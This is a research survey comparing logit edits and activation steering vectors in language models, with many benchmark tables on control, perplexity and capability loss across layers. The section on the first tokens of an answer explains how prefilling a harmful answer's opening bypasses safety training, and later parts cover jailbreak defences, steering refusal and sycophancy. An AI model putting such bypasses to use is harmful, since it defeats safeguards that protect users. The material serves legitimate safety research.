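Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a small language model as a classifier. They trained it on labelled texts, such as positive and negative film reviews, so that its predictions depend on the label. If $c$ is the wanted class and $\bar c$ the unwanted one, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text so far, including a candidate next token, belongs to the wanted class:

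$$P(c\mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid c)+P(\bar c)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid \bar c)}, \qquad z'_k = z_k + \omega \log P(c \mid x_{<t},\, x_t = k)$$

The number $\omega$ sets the strength. Comparing the two labels cancels what they have in common, so a classifier trained on film reviews doesn't push every text towards films. GPT-2 XL took 0.095 seconds per token with GeDi and 0.060 without it, while PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the hidden states using a classifier, took 3.1 seconds.

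Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two extra models, an expert fine-tuned on text with the wanted property and an anti-expert fine-tuned on text with the opposite property. They added the difference between the two models' logits to those of the original model:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

Before doing so, they discarded tokens with a low probability under the original model, so that the extra models couldn't introduce words that make no sense in context.

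Without steering, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations sampled per prompt. GeDi reduced this to 22% and DExperts to 13%. Perplexity rose from 25 to 60 with GeDi but only to 32 with DExperts, and human raters found the DExperts text as fluent as the unsteered text. PPLM, which edits the model's internal activations, left toxicity at 52% and raised perplexity to 33. This early comparison favours editing the logits, but it is weak evidence about modern steering vectors because PPLM hardly reduced toxicity.

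### A table of word counts

In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) replaced the extra models with a table of word counts. Their method, SWAI, starts from texts that have a wanted property, such as easy news articles, and texts that lack it. For each token $k$, they compute how much more common it is in the first group, as a log-odds ratio divided by its standard error:

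$$s(k) = \frac{\log\dfrac{c_k}{N-c_k} \;-\; \log\dfrac{c'_k}{N'-c'_k}}{\sqrt{1/c_k + 1/c'_k}}$$

Here $c_k$ is the token's count among the $N$ tokens of the first group, and $c'_k$ and $N'$ are the same for the second. The method also adds a small amount to each count to stabilise the scores of rare tokens. Dividing by the standard error keeps rare words from dominating the table. Suppose the easy texts contain 100,000 tokens and the others 200,000. A word that occurs 200 times in the easy texts and 100 times in the others scores about 11. A word that occurs twice in the easy texts and once in the others scores about 1, although both words are four times as common in the easy texts as in the others.

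At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely next tokens, ranks them by this table and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top half. This multiplies the odds of each favoured token against any token without the bonus by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$. If the favoured tokens have a combined probability of 30%, the bonus raises it to 66%, but a combined probability of 1% rises to only 4%. The edit therefore mostly affects the choice between words that were already likely, and rarely overrides a confident prediction.

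An and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite news articles at one of three reading levels and Wikipedia editors' requests in a polite, neutral or impolite tone. GPT-4o then classified each text by reading level or politeness.

| Method | Reading level, accuracy | Reading level, perplexity | Politeness, accuracy | Politeness, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 12.0 | 56.7% | 18.6 |
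| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.9 | 22.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.1 | 68.8% | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.9 | 77.2% | 25.9 |

For reading level, SWAI was far more accurate than prompting and had lower perplexity. For politeness, SWAI was also more accurate than prompting, but its perplexity was about 40% higher. DExperts achieved more than half of SWAI's gain in politeness accuracy, with lower perplexity than prompting.

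The gains over the other methods are probably smaller than they look. An and colleagues used the base version of the model, which was not trained to follow instructions, so prompting is a weak baseline. On reading level, prompting scored close to the 33% that guessing would give. The DExperts result for reading level may not come from a three-way test, because its reported precision, recall and F1 score are exactly what one would get if every text had the same target level.

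Control over reading level depends on the scores in the table. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores between tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they used the table for advanced texts while aiming for elementary ones, accuracy on the elementary class fell from 92% to 10%. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 71% of texts on average.

Neither accuracy nor perplexity measures whether the text is true. One elementary-level sample follows the claim that rainforests don't exist only in Africa with "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa." The sentence is fluent and at the right level, but its content makes no sense. An unsteered model of this size can make the same kind of mistake, so SWAI may not have caused this one.

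In the toxicity test, SWAI had a precision of 98% and a recall of 38%. Recall here is the share of texts meant to be toxic that the judge labeled toxic, so it measures how well SWAI produces toxic text rather than how well it prevents such text. With prompting alone, the model almost never wrote toxic text, even when asked to, so there was little toxicity for SWAI to suppress.

The table for toxicity may also have a side effect. The tokens most typical of toxic text include "her", "woman" and "black", as well as insults and obscenities. Steering away from toxicity with this table would make a model somewhat less likely to mention women or Black people in any context, though An and colleagues don't measure this effect.

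The study shows that a simple logit edit can control style, but it has no activation-steering baseline, so it doesn't compare steering at different depths.

### Contrasting late and early layers

A model's own earlier layers can also supply the contrast. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the unembedding to the state at an earlier layer $M$ as well as at the last layer $N$. This gives two sets of next-token probabilities, $q_M$ and $q_N$. They then scored each token by how much its probability grows between the two layers:

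$$z'_k = \begin{cases}\log q_N(k) - \log q_M(k) & \text{if } q_N(k) \ge 0.1\,\max_j q_N(j)\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

DoLa is based on the idea that earlier layers predict what sounds plausible and later layers add factual knowledge. Suppose a model is naming the capital of Washington state. The last layer gives "Seattle" 40% and "Olympia" 30%, while an earlier layer gives them 40% and 5%. Dividing the last layer's probabilities by the earlier layer's gives ratios of 1 and 6, which normalise to 14% for "Seattle" and 86% for "Olympia". For each token, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. It reads several layers but changes none of them, so it is still a logit edit.

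On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 25.6% to 32.2% and the share of probability it assigned to true answers from 40.6% to 63.8%. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found that part of the second gain came from a missing softmax. Without the softmax, the scores are not log-probabilities, and summing them over an answer can favour it because of its length. With the softmax added, the share was 52%.

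They then tested ten models from seven families, choosing the best settings for each. Accuracy rose by 6 points in the original LLaMA-7B and by 3 in Pythia 6.9B. It didn't change in five models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo families, and it fell by 2 to 5 points in Llama 2 70B and two Qwen 2 models. On a second test of factual accuracy, only the original LLaMA gained more than one point.

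Da Silva and colleagues suggest that subtracting the earlier layer's predictions doesn't help because that layer contains little information about which answer is right. When they applied the unembedding at every layer, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both started very low and then rose sharply at the same layer. This fits Billa's finding that one-word answers become readable only in roughly the last quarter of the network.

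### What a logit edit can and cannot change

In principle, a logit edit can produce any next-token probabilities. If steering at layer 10 changes each token's probability from $p$ to $p'$, adding $\log p' - \log p$ to its logit has the same effect. The difficulty is knowing how much to add. With a steering vector, the model's later layers calculate this. DExperts uses two more models, and SWAI uses a table that contains no information about what the text means.

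A table is enough to control features of writing that depend on choosing between words that would all fit. It can also work over long passages. When An and colleagues had the model freely continue one or two opening sentences, the judge recognised the intended reading level 78% of the time. The effect probably builds on itself, because each chosen word becomes context for later ones, and a text that begins in plain words tends to continue in plain words.

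A logit edit can't change what the model has already computed for the current token. Like any edit after the last layer, it affects later computation only by changing which token the model writes.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* that a simple probe can predict the length of a model's reasoning from its internal state before the model writes the first reasoning token, with a correlation above 0.8 in several models. They could shorten the reasoning by subtracting a steering vector for difficult problems, which also changed the logit of the marker that ends the reasoning. Raising or lowering that logit directly would not change the model's internal estimate of how much reasoning the problem needs.

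### The first few tokens of an answer

The first few words of an answer often determine the rest, including whether the model refuses a harmful request. An edit to the logits at the start of the answer can therefore affect everything that follows, even though it is made after the network's last layer.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this on 330 harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", this fell to 2.1%. They also measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of base and safety-trained models along harmful answers. It was much larger at the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mostly changed how answers begin. Supplying the opening of a harmful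 answer can therefore bypass much of the training. When Qi and colleagues did this, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, used the same property as a defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. They then combined the original model's probabilities $p$ with the copy's probabilities $p_e$:

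$$P(k) \propto p(k) + \alpha\,\big(p_e(k) - p(k)\big), \qquad \alpha = 3$$

This method changes the probabilities rather than the logits, but at the same point in the network. It restricts the choice to tokens that rank high in both models. It applies only to the first two tokens of the answer, after which the original model continues alone.

In Vicuna 7B, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time without the defence and between 0% and 9% with it. The defence slightly lowered scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot follows ordinary instructions, from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10 in Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 in Llama 2.

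These success rates probably make the defence look better than it is, since any answer with a stock refusal phrase counts as safe. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 answers (12%) the model first refused and then complied anyway. They call this rare, but the phrase count would treat those answers as safe. GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, which don't depend on such phrases, also fell steeply. For one attack, the average fell from 4.7 to 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The defence works, but two tokens are not always enough to determine the rest of the answer.

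Researchers have since tried to make safety training affect later parts of the answer. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training schedule that suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as much in total as DPO, a standard method of training on preferences, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens.

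A model's hidden states can show that an answer is harmful while the model is still writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), where "depth" again means position in the text, took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserted it partway through an answer. The hidden states at this marker separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than those at the generated tokens, and the separation improved as the answer got longer. A table of token scores can't use this signal because it doesn't read the hidden states.

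### Logit edits and steering vectors on the same task

In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison between a logit edit and a steering vector. They wanted to shorten the reasoning of models that keep rechecking their work or switching approaches. The logit edit lowered the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", usually by 3. The steering vector was the average state at paragraph breaks before ordinary solution steps, minus the average at breaks before rechecks and switches. They added this vector at every paragraph break, at layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller models and layer 55 of 64 in the largest. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

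| Model and task | No edit | Logit penalty | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, maths | 67.0% (4,526) | 76.6% (3,340) | 78.0% (3,154) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, maths | 85.8% (3,389) | 87.4% (2,807) | 89.4% (2,661) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, maths | 90.4% (2,113) | 89.4% (1,966) | 91.0% (1,716) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, code | 18.5% (8,205) | 25.8% (7,050) | 28.5% (6,923) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 44.5% (6,856) | 46.3% (6,065) | 51.7% (5,974) |
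| QwQ-32B-Preview, code | 62.5% (6,016) | 63.0% (5,847) | 63.5% (5,309) |

The steering vector gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than the penalty in every row, but most of its advantages were small. With 500 maths problems, a difference of one or two points could be due to chance. When the models sampled their answers instead of always taking the most likely token, the vector's lead was 0.4 to 1.3 points in maths and 1.3 to 4.0 points in code.

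With the penalty on "wait", the models more often used other phrases to recheck their work, such as "let me double-check". The vector made these phrases rarer too, so it weakened the tendency to recheck and did not just suppress particular words. Depth may not be the only reason for the different results, because the penalty applied to every token and the vector only to paragraph breaks.

Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa on LLaMA-7B with inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. DoLa was more accurate on multiple-choice questions (32.2% against 25.9%). When the model wrote its own answers, inference-time intervention scored slightly higher for truth and informativeness combined (43.5% against 40.8%).

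Another way to steer at the output is to choose between whole sentences. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, had a reasoning model write several candidates for each next sentence. After each candidate, they used a probe on the model's internal state to predict how likely the model was to eventually show a certain behaviour, such as sycophancy or refusal. They kept the sentence with the highest or lowest prediction and continued from there. This method leaves the logits and internal states unchanged, so the unedited model writes every sentence, but it requires extra computation for the discarded sentences.

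They compared this with steering vectors on six behaviours in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering each behaviour up and down. The two methods had about equally strong effects. Choosing sentences raised perplexity in one of the 12 cases, and steering vectors raised it in nine. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, steering vectors had the stronger effect on three behaviours but ruined almost all of the text on the other three.

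This comparison puts steering vectors at a disadvantage. Kortukov and colleagues scaled each vector to the length of the average internal state and tried multipliers only in steps of 0.5, so their weakest edit was roughly half as long as the internal state. Jeong and colleagues got strong effects at 20% to 30% of that length. Kortukov and colleagues also searched only three layers. They allowed only steering strengths at which fewer than 10% of answers broke the required format, but choosing sentences for more sycophancy broke it in 15%. Selecting from a model's own sentences probably disrupts the model less than strongly steering its internal states, but weaker steering might have removed much of the difference.

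## Studies that measure damage to capability and fluency

Few researchers have measured both control and side effects at several depths. Billa did, but only for prompts with one-word answers. Most researchers who carefully measure damage pick one layer and stay with it, so they learn more about how to steer at a given depth than about which depth to choose.

### A sweep that includes perplexity

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) reports one of the few layer sweeps that also record damage. The study steered masked diffusion language models, which start with every token hidden and fill in the tokens over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Each pass runs through all the layers. The sweep used MDLM, a small model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11.

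To find directions for steering, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. At each layer they picked 50 features that separate positive from negative film reviews, and they shifted those features in three neighbouring layers at once. They tried strengths from −3 to 3 and generated 512 texts at each. The swing in the table is the difference in the share of positive texts between strengths −3 and 3.

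| Layers steered | Swing (percentage points) | Range of perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 74.2 | 42–51 |
| 7–9 | 70.3 | 40–49 |
| 8–10 | 62.1 | 40–46 |
| 9–11 | 59.8 | 40–43 |

There seems to be a trade-off between stronger control in the middle of the network and less damage near the output. But all four windows used the same range of strengths, so the late edit may do less damage only because its overall effect is weaker. A matched-control comparison would test this by reducing the strength at layers 5–7 until the swing is 59.8 points, then checking whether the highest perplexity is still above 43.

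The quadratic rule for small edits gives a rough estimate of the damage from steering layers 5–7 less strongly. If the width of the perplexity range measures damage, the damage is 9 for layers 5–7 and 3 for layers 9–11. Cutting the early window's swing from 74.2 to 59.8 would multiply its damage by $(59.8/74.2)^2 \approx 0.65$, leaving about 6, still twice the late window's. I would not rely on this estimate, because an edit that moves the share of positive texts from 2% to 76% is not small. Near the top of an S-curve, a slightly smaller swing requires much less strength, so the true damage could be well under 6.

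The sweep also leaves out early layers, because its first window begins at a fractional depth of 0.45. The same strength setting produced shifts of different sizes at different layers, because the method scales each feature's shift to the average difference between positive and negative texts at that layer, which varies with depth.

Perplexity can improve while fluency gets worse, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Strong steering produced such text in LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. One steering method lowered perplexity from 7.1 to 5.1 while a judge's fluency score fell from 3.56 to 2.64 out of 5. In MDLM the two measures largely agree, so the perplexities in the table are probably a reasonable guide to fluency.

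### Rotating the stream at selected layers

*Selective Steering* tries to limit damage by editing only some layers and by rotating the residual stream, which leaves its length unchanged. The rotation takes place in a plane. One axis, $b_1$, is the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the other captures most of the way that direction varies between layers. Write $h_P$ for the part of the stream in this plane and $h_\perp$ for the rest. Vu and Nguyen's earlier method and the new one are then

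$$h' = h_\perp + \lVert h_P\rVert\, u(\theta) \quad \text{(Vu and Nguyen)}, \qquad h' = h_\perp + R_\theta\, h_P \quad \text{(Selective Steering)}$$

where $u(\theta)$ is the vector of length 1 at angle $\theta$ in the plane and $R_\theta$ turns a vector by $\theta$. The earlier method points every state at the same angle, whereas the new one turns each state by the same amount from wherever it was.

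The earlier formula doesn't change the stream's length, although *Selective Steering* claims that it does and attributes the collapse of the text to this change. Since $h_\perp$ is at right angles to the plane, the squared length after either edit is $\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2 + \lVert h_P\rVert^2$, the same as before. The paper's proof shows only that the earlier formula moves the state even at $\theta = 0$, which doesn't alter the state's length. A more likely cause of the collapse is that the earlier formula points all states the same way within the plane, which erases the differences between them there, while turning them all by the same angle preserves those differences.

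To choose layers, the method projects the average state on harmful prompts, $\mu_+$, and on harmless ones, $\mu_-$, onto $b_1$. It steers only the layers where the two projections have opposite signs:

$$(\mu_+^{(\ell)}\cdot b_1)\,(\mu_-^{(\ell)}\cdot b_1) < 0$$

In the earliest layers, the two groups' projections are close to zero and overlap. Opposite signs appear in the middle and later layers. Requiring opposite signs makes sense for a rotation, because half a turn carries a state from one side of zero to the other. But the rule does not measure how far apart the groups are, so a layer with projections of 9 and 1 would fail while one with 0.5 and −0.5 would pass.

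The tests covered eight models and five benchmarks of 100 questions each, on topics including science, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each method ran at the angle that gave it the most control. The table shows average accuracy in percent for four of the models. The "conditional" column shows results for a version of Vu and Nguyen's method that edits only states already leaning towards $b_1$.

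| Model | No steering | All layers | All layers, conditional | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 50.0 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.2 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.4 | 0.2 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 58.0 |

Steering at selected layers barely lowered scores on these benchmarks, and it usually produced more coherent text. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of repeated four-token sequences, averaged over all angles, was 82% with all layers, 42% with the conditional version and 2% with selected layers. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with 10%, 6% and 11% respectively.

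This comparison can't separate the effect of layer choice from the effect of the formula, because the all-layer methods also use the earlier formula. An ablation applied the new rotation to different sets of layers, including all of them, the first half and the second half. It measured only control, not benchmark performance or coherence, so it doesn't show how much damage the layer rule prevents.

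The conditional column suggests that much of the reduction in damage can come from choosing which states to edit rather than which layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing every layer did hardly any harm as long as the method skipped states that pointed away from $b_1$. Benchmark questions are harmless, so the method probably skipped many of their states.

### Steering within a capability budget

Raj searched for the layer and strength that gave the most control while limiting the loss of capability on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). After fixing the layer and strength for each behaviour, Raj tested the edits on new questions. Each limit on capability loss had 56 cases, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering.

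With a limit of 1 percentage point, the procedure left the model unsteered in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the 24 edits it did make, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 edits (72.7%) passed both tests, and with a limit of 5 points, 43 of 56 did (76.8%).

Control was stable across questions. The selected edits moved the two-choice probability by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. However, the guarantee about capability did not hold under the tight budget.

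Some of those failures reflect statistical uncertainty, because an edit passes only if the lower end of its confidence interval stays within the budget. Suppose an edit changes whether 5% of answers are correct, half for the better and half for the worse, so that average accuracy stays the same. With 1,500 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.05/1500}$, or 0.58 points, and the interval reaches down to −1.1, so the edit would fail a 1-point budget. Raj acknowledges the problem, and the 37.5% should not be read as the share of edits that actually lower accuracy by less than a point.

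Raj tuned random vectors to match the KL divergence of the real vectors on unrelated prompts. Averaged within each model, these random vectors moved the behaviour by at most 0.014, compared with 0.08 to 0.17 for the real vectors. Random vectors of the same length as the real ones had no larger effect, and neither did vectors built from the same examples after shuffling the labels for which answer showed the behaviour.

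The KL-matched control could become a good test of depth if the strength at each layer were set to produce the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts, and the layers were then compared for how much control they give over the model. Raj ran the KL-matched control only at the layers already chosen.

The study measures a side effect across depths only in the experiment at a fixed relative dose, where other behaviours shifted most at a fractional depth of 0.42. In a 32-layer model that is layer 13, which the selection procedure picked for 15 of the 21 combinations of behaviour and 32-layer model.

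Steering at layer 13 therefore worked best but also affected other behaviours most. Perhaps some layers have more influence over answers of every kind. If so, layer 13 may be no worse a choice than its neighbours, because weaker steering there could achieve the same control. The experiment can't settle this, since it paired each behaviour only with the six others and doesn't report the intended effect at the same steering strength.

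The similarity between two steering vectors poorly predicted how steering one behaviour would affect another. It was weakly related to the direction of the effect (a rank correlation of 0.29), and the size of the similarity had almost no relation to the size of the effect (0.04). Avoiding similar vectors is therefore not a reliable way to prevent side effects.

Raj tried nine strengths at each of nine layers around the peak, but ran the benchmarks only after eliminating eight of those layers. The layer and strength were therefore never chosen together under the limit on capability loss. A neighbouring layer might have given more control for the same loss, as layer 14 may have done in Jeong and colleagues' test.

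### Damage that the budget missed

Raj's 3-point budget did not prevent losses on GSM8K and Wikipedia text, and these losses tended to grow with the relative dose. The rank correlation with relative dose was 0.82 for the loss in predicting Wikipedia text and 0.57 for the loss on GSM8K. When two layers give similar control, it would therefore be reasonable to look first at the one that needs the smaller relative dose, though most of the edits behind these correlations were in a narrow band of layers.

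In free text, refusal, like hallucination, did not reliably change in the direction it was steered. Steering it downwards lowered its grade from 2.62 to 2.25 out of 4, but steering it upwards also lowered the grade, to 2.51.

In Llama 3.1 8B, 7 of 24 answers steered toward less refusal and 5 of 24 steered toward more hallucination had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj excluded these prompts before grading, so the grades omit the worst failures. A benchmark that reads only one answer letter can't detect this kind of damage, and neither can HellaSwag, which scores prewritten endings.

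Control also weakened when the topic changed. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. In the nine cases where the vector clearly worked on its own topic, the median edit kept 46.5% of its effect on the other topic. Raising the strength to make up the difference would presumably reduce the model's capability.

### Twenty-three methods, mostly at layer 20

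Yang and colleagues compared 23 ways of steering, including prompting and fine-tuning, on their benchmark, SteerScope. Of its 15 metrics, one measures control, eleven measure side effects, and three measure how well a method generalises and how much it depends on its training data. The task is to work one of 500 concepts into answers to ordinary instructions. A combined side-effect score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten points on a 100-point scale across the eleven side-effect metrics.

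Every method that edits the internal state and gave more control than prompting also had larger side effects. The clearest case is A-PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte's method of editing all layers with a strength that varies from token to token. It raised the concept score (out of 2) by 1.20 points in Gemma 2 2B, with a combined side-effect score of 0.11, and by 1.30 points in Gemma 2 9B, with a combined side-effect score of 0.12.

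This result does not depend on weighting the metrics equally. Yang and colleagues redrew the weights at random a million times, and in more than 99.8% of draws no other method beat prompting on both control and side effects. When they drew weights that put nearly all the weight on a few metrics, the share was still 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger.

That doesn't make prompting the best method at every level of control. A prompt has no adjustable strength, so it gives only one combination of control and damage, and some steering methods reach higher levels of control. A user who needs the concept to be unmistakable may accept the extra damage from steering.

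All the single-layer methods in the benchmark act at layer 20, which is late in the 2B model and near the middle of the 9B model. The two models also differ in size, ability and number of layers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of depth. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 because the designers of three of the methods had trained and tested them there, not because it performed best in a sweep over layers.

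Layer-by-layer tests on longer passages often found that steering fades in late layers, so the single-layer methods might have done better in the 2B model at an earlier layer. But layer choice can't fully explain the main result, because A-PSR edits every layer and still had larger side effects than prompting.

### How much the damage varies at one layer

The results for Gemma 2 2B on English prompts allow a comparison at roughly equal control. Scores in the table run from 0 to 2, and losses are relative to the unsteered model. Relevance measures whether the answer still addresses the instruction.

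| Method | Where it acts | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Input text | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| HyperSteer | Layer 20 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| S-PSR | Layer 20 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Difference of means | Layer 20 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | All layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

HyperSteer uses a trained network to produce a vector from a description of the concept, and S-PSR is the single-layer version of A-PSR. Both gave almost the same control as the fixed prompt, but S-PSR reduced fluency more than twice as much as HyperSteer did at the same layer. The difference of means, essentially the CAA recipe, gave less than half as much control as these three methods and still reduced fluency more than HyperSteer did.

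Differences this large at one layer make it hard to compare depths across studies. A late layer in one paper may look worse than a middle layer in another only because its vector was worse. A useful sweep has to build its vectors with the same method at every layer, and ideally repeat this with other methods, since a method that suits one depth may not suit another.

A-PSR gave more control than S-PSR and did less damage on both measures, perhaps because its edits at different layers are trained together. S-PSR might also have done better at a middle layer, since layer 20 is late in this model.

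Yang and colleagues then gave the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The gain in concept score mostly remained, but the loss of relevance grew for 11 of the 13 methods they could compare, and for HyperSteer it rose from 0.34 to 0.72. Two edits that give equal control on English prompts may therefore do different amounts of damage on other inputs.

In the 2B model, some vectors slightly raised MMLU accuracy at low strength, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. An effect that changes sign when the vector is reversed has a part proportional to the steering strength, whereas the theorem for small edits predicts damage that grows with the square of the strength. But the theorem is about how well a perfectly trained model predicts ordinary text, and a benchmark score may not be at its peak before steering. At low strength, a side effect may therefore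 depend more on how the concept relates to the benchmark than on the depth of the edited layer.

### Limiting the disturbance to other text

Some methods reduce side effects without moving the edit to another layer. KL-constrained steering, which Raj mentions as a related approach, limits how far the edit may shift the model's predictions. The simplest version measures the KL divergence on ordinary prompts and lowers the steering strength until the divergence is small enough.

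On its own this gives up control to save capability, and the trade between them stays the same. To improve the trade, the limit has to shape the direction as well. Let $g$ be the effect of a small push $v$ on the target behaviour, and let $F$ be the matrix that gives its KL divergence on ordinary text. The least disturbing push that achieves a given control $c$ is

$$\min_v\ \tfrac12\, v^\top F v \quad \text{subject to}\quad g^\top v = c, \qquad v = c\,\frac{F^{-1}g}{g^\top F^{-1} g}$$

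In an invented example with two coordinates, the behaviour responds equally to both, but a push along the second disturbs ordinary text nine times as much as a push along the first. An even split of 0.5 and 0.5 gives one unit of control with a divergence of 1.25. The best split, 0.9 and 0.1, gives the same control with a divergence of only 0.45, and the improvement comes entirely from the change in direction. A sweep that uses plain averages can therefore underrate a layer, as the flat vectors of Azizi and colleagues did in practice.

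### Steering only where or when it is needed

Steering strength can also depend on the state or the token. In *Selective Steering*'s comparison, conditional rotation raised Llama 3.1 8B's average benchmark accuracy from 50.0% to 67.2% while still acting at every layer, and the gates of Cai and colleagues improved steering near the output. But varying the strength doesn't guarantee a good result. S-PSR varies its strength from token to token, yet HyperSteer did less damage than S-PSR at the same layer while achieving the same control.

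Zhou and colleagues varied the steering strength over time instead. In the diffusion models they studied, some properties of a text settle earlier than others. In MDLM, half of the topic signal had emerged 2% of the way through generation, and half of the sentiment signal by 23%. Steering a property before it starts to form or after it has settled adds damage and little control. If steering with strength $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ gives control $s_t\alpha_t$ and causes damage $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$, the best strength is proportional to $s_t/c_t$. This is the same calculation as for the direction, with steps in place of coordinates.

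The adaptive schedule sets the steering strength by how fast the relevant features grow at each stage, because $s_t$ and $c_t$ can't be observed directly. In MDLM, averaged over sentiment, topic and style, constant steering scored 89.5% on the classifiers that measure control, with a perplexity of 86.3. The adaptive schedule scored 89.1%, with a perplexity of 59.7. Without steering, the perplexity was 46.0.

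At the same nominal strength but with unequal control, the adaptive schedule's text was at least as good as that of constant steering in 97.5% of comparisons. This is expected because the schedule lowers the strength for much of the process and so applies less steering overall. At matched control, its text was better in 82.2% of comparisons. The second figure is more meaningful. The late window in the layer sweep has not been tested at matched control.

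### Training a model to tolerate the edit

A developer who can change the weights has another option, which is to train the model so that steering disturbs it less. The training keeps the steering vector switched on and, on ordinary prompts $x$, penalises any departure from the original model's predictions:

$$\min_{\text{weights}}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{trained, steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

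The model learns to ignore the vector on these prompts. If the training leaves out the prompts where steering is meant to work, the vector may keep its effect there. The later layers can thus learn the selectivity that a plain average vector lacks. This protection holds only to the extent that the training prompts are representative, and the model may learn to ignore the vector on all prompts.

This remedy would also distort a layer sweep. A model trained to tolerate a vector at layer 12 would probably perform best when steered at that layer, even if another layer worked better in the original model. A fair comparison would need a separately trained copy for each layer.

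## Refusal, jailbreaks and deception

Steering vectors can push a model towards refusing harmful requests, withstanding jailbreaks and telling the truth, but researchers know only roughly which layers work best. They have compared layers for refusal and for honesty under pressure, and steering the middle of the network usually worked best, but they measured the damage from steering at one layer at most. For strategic deception, the strongest result comes from an experiment at a single layer.

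### Refusal rates by layer

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, steered the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, towards refusing harmful requests. They edited the features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer. By comparing pairs of prompts, they found a set $I_+$ of features that were active only with the wanted behaviour and a set $I_-$ that were active only with its opposite. The edit strengthens the first set and switches off the second:

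$$z'_j = \begin{cases} z_j + k\,\bar z_j^{+} & j \in I_+ \\ 0 & j \in I_- \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar z_j^{+}$ is the feature's average value on the wanted examples and $k$ is the strength. The autoencoder then turns the edited features back into a residual stream state.

He and colleagues applied this method and CAA at each layer in turn and recorded how often the model refused. Both methods worked best at about layers 8 to 13 (fractional depths of 0.3 to 0.5) and less well at earlier or later layers. That range lies within the much wider range Azizi and colleagues found for refusal across three models.

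This sweep doesn't distinguish the layers very well, because the model already refused 94% of the 200 requests without steering. Steering could therefore add at most 12 refusals. At layer 10, CAA raised the rate to 99% and the sparse method raised it to 100%, a difference of two requests. He and colleagues don't say whether they readjusted the strength at each layer. If they didn't, the late edits were probably weaker relative to the residual stream, whose norm grows with depth in Gemma models.

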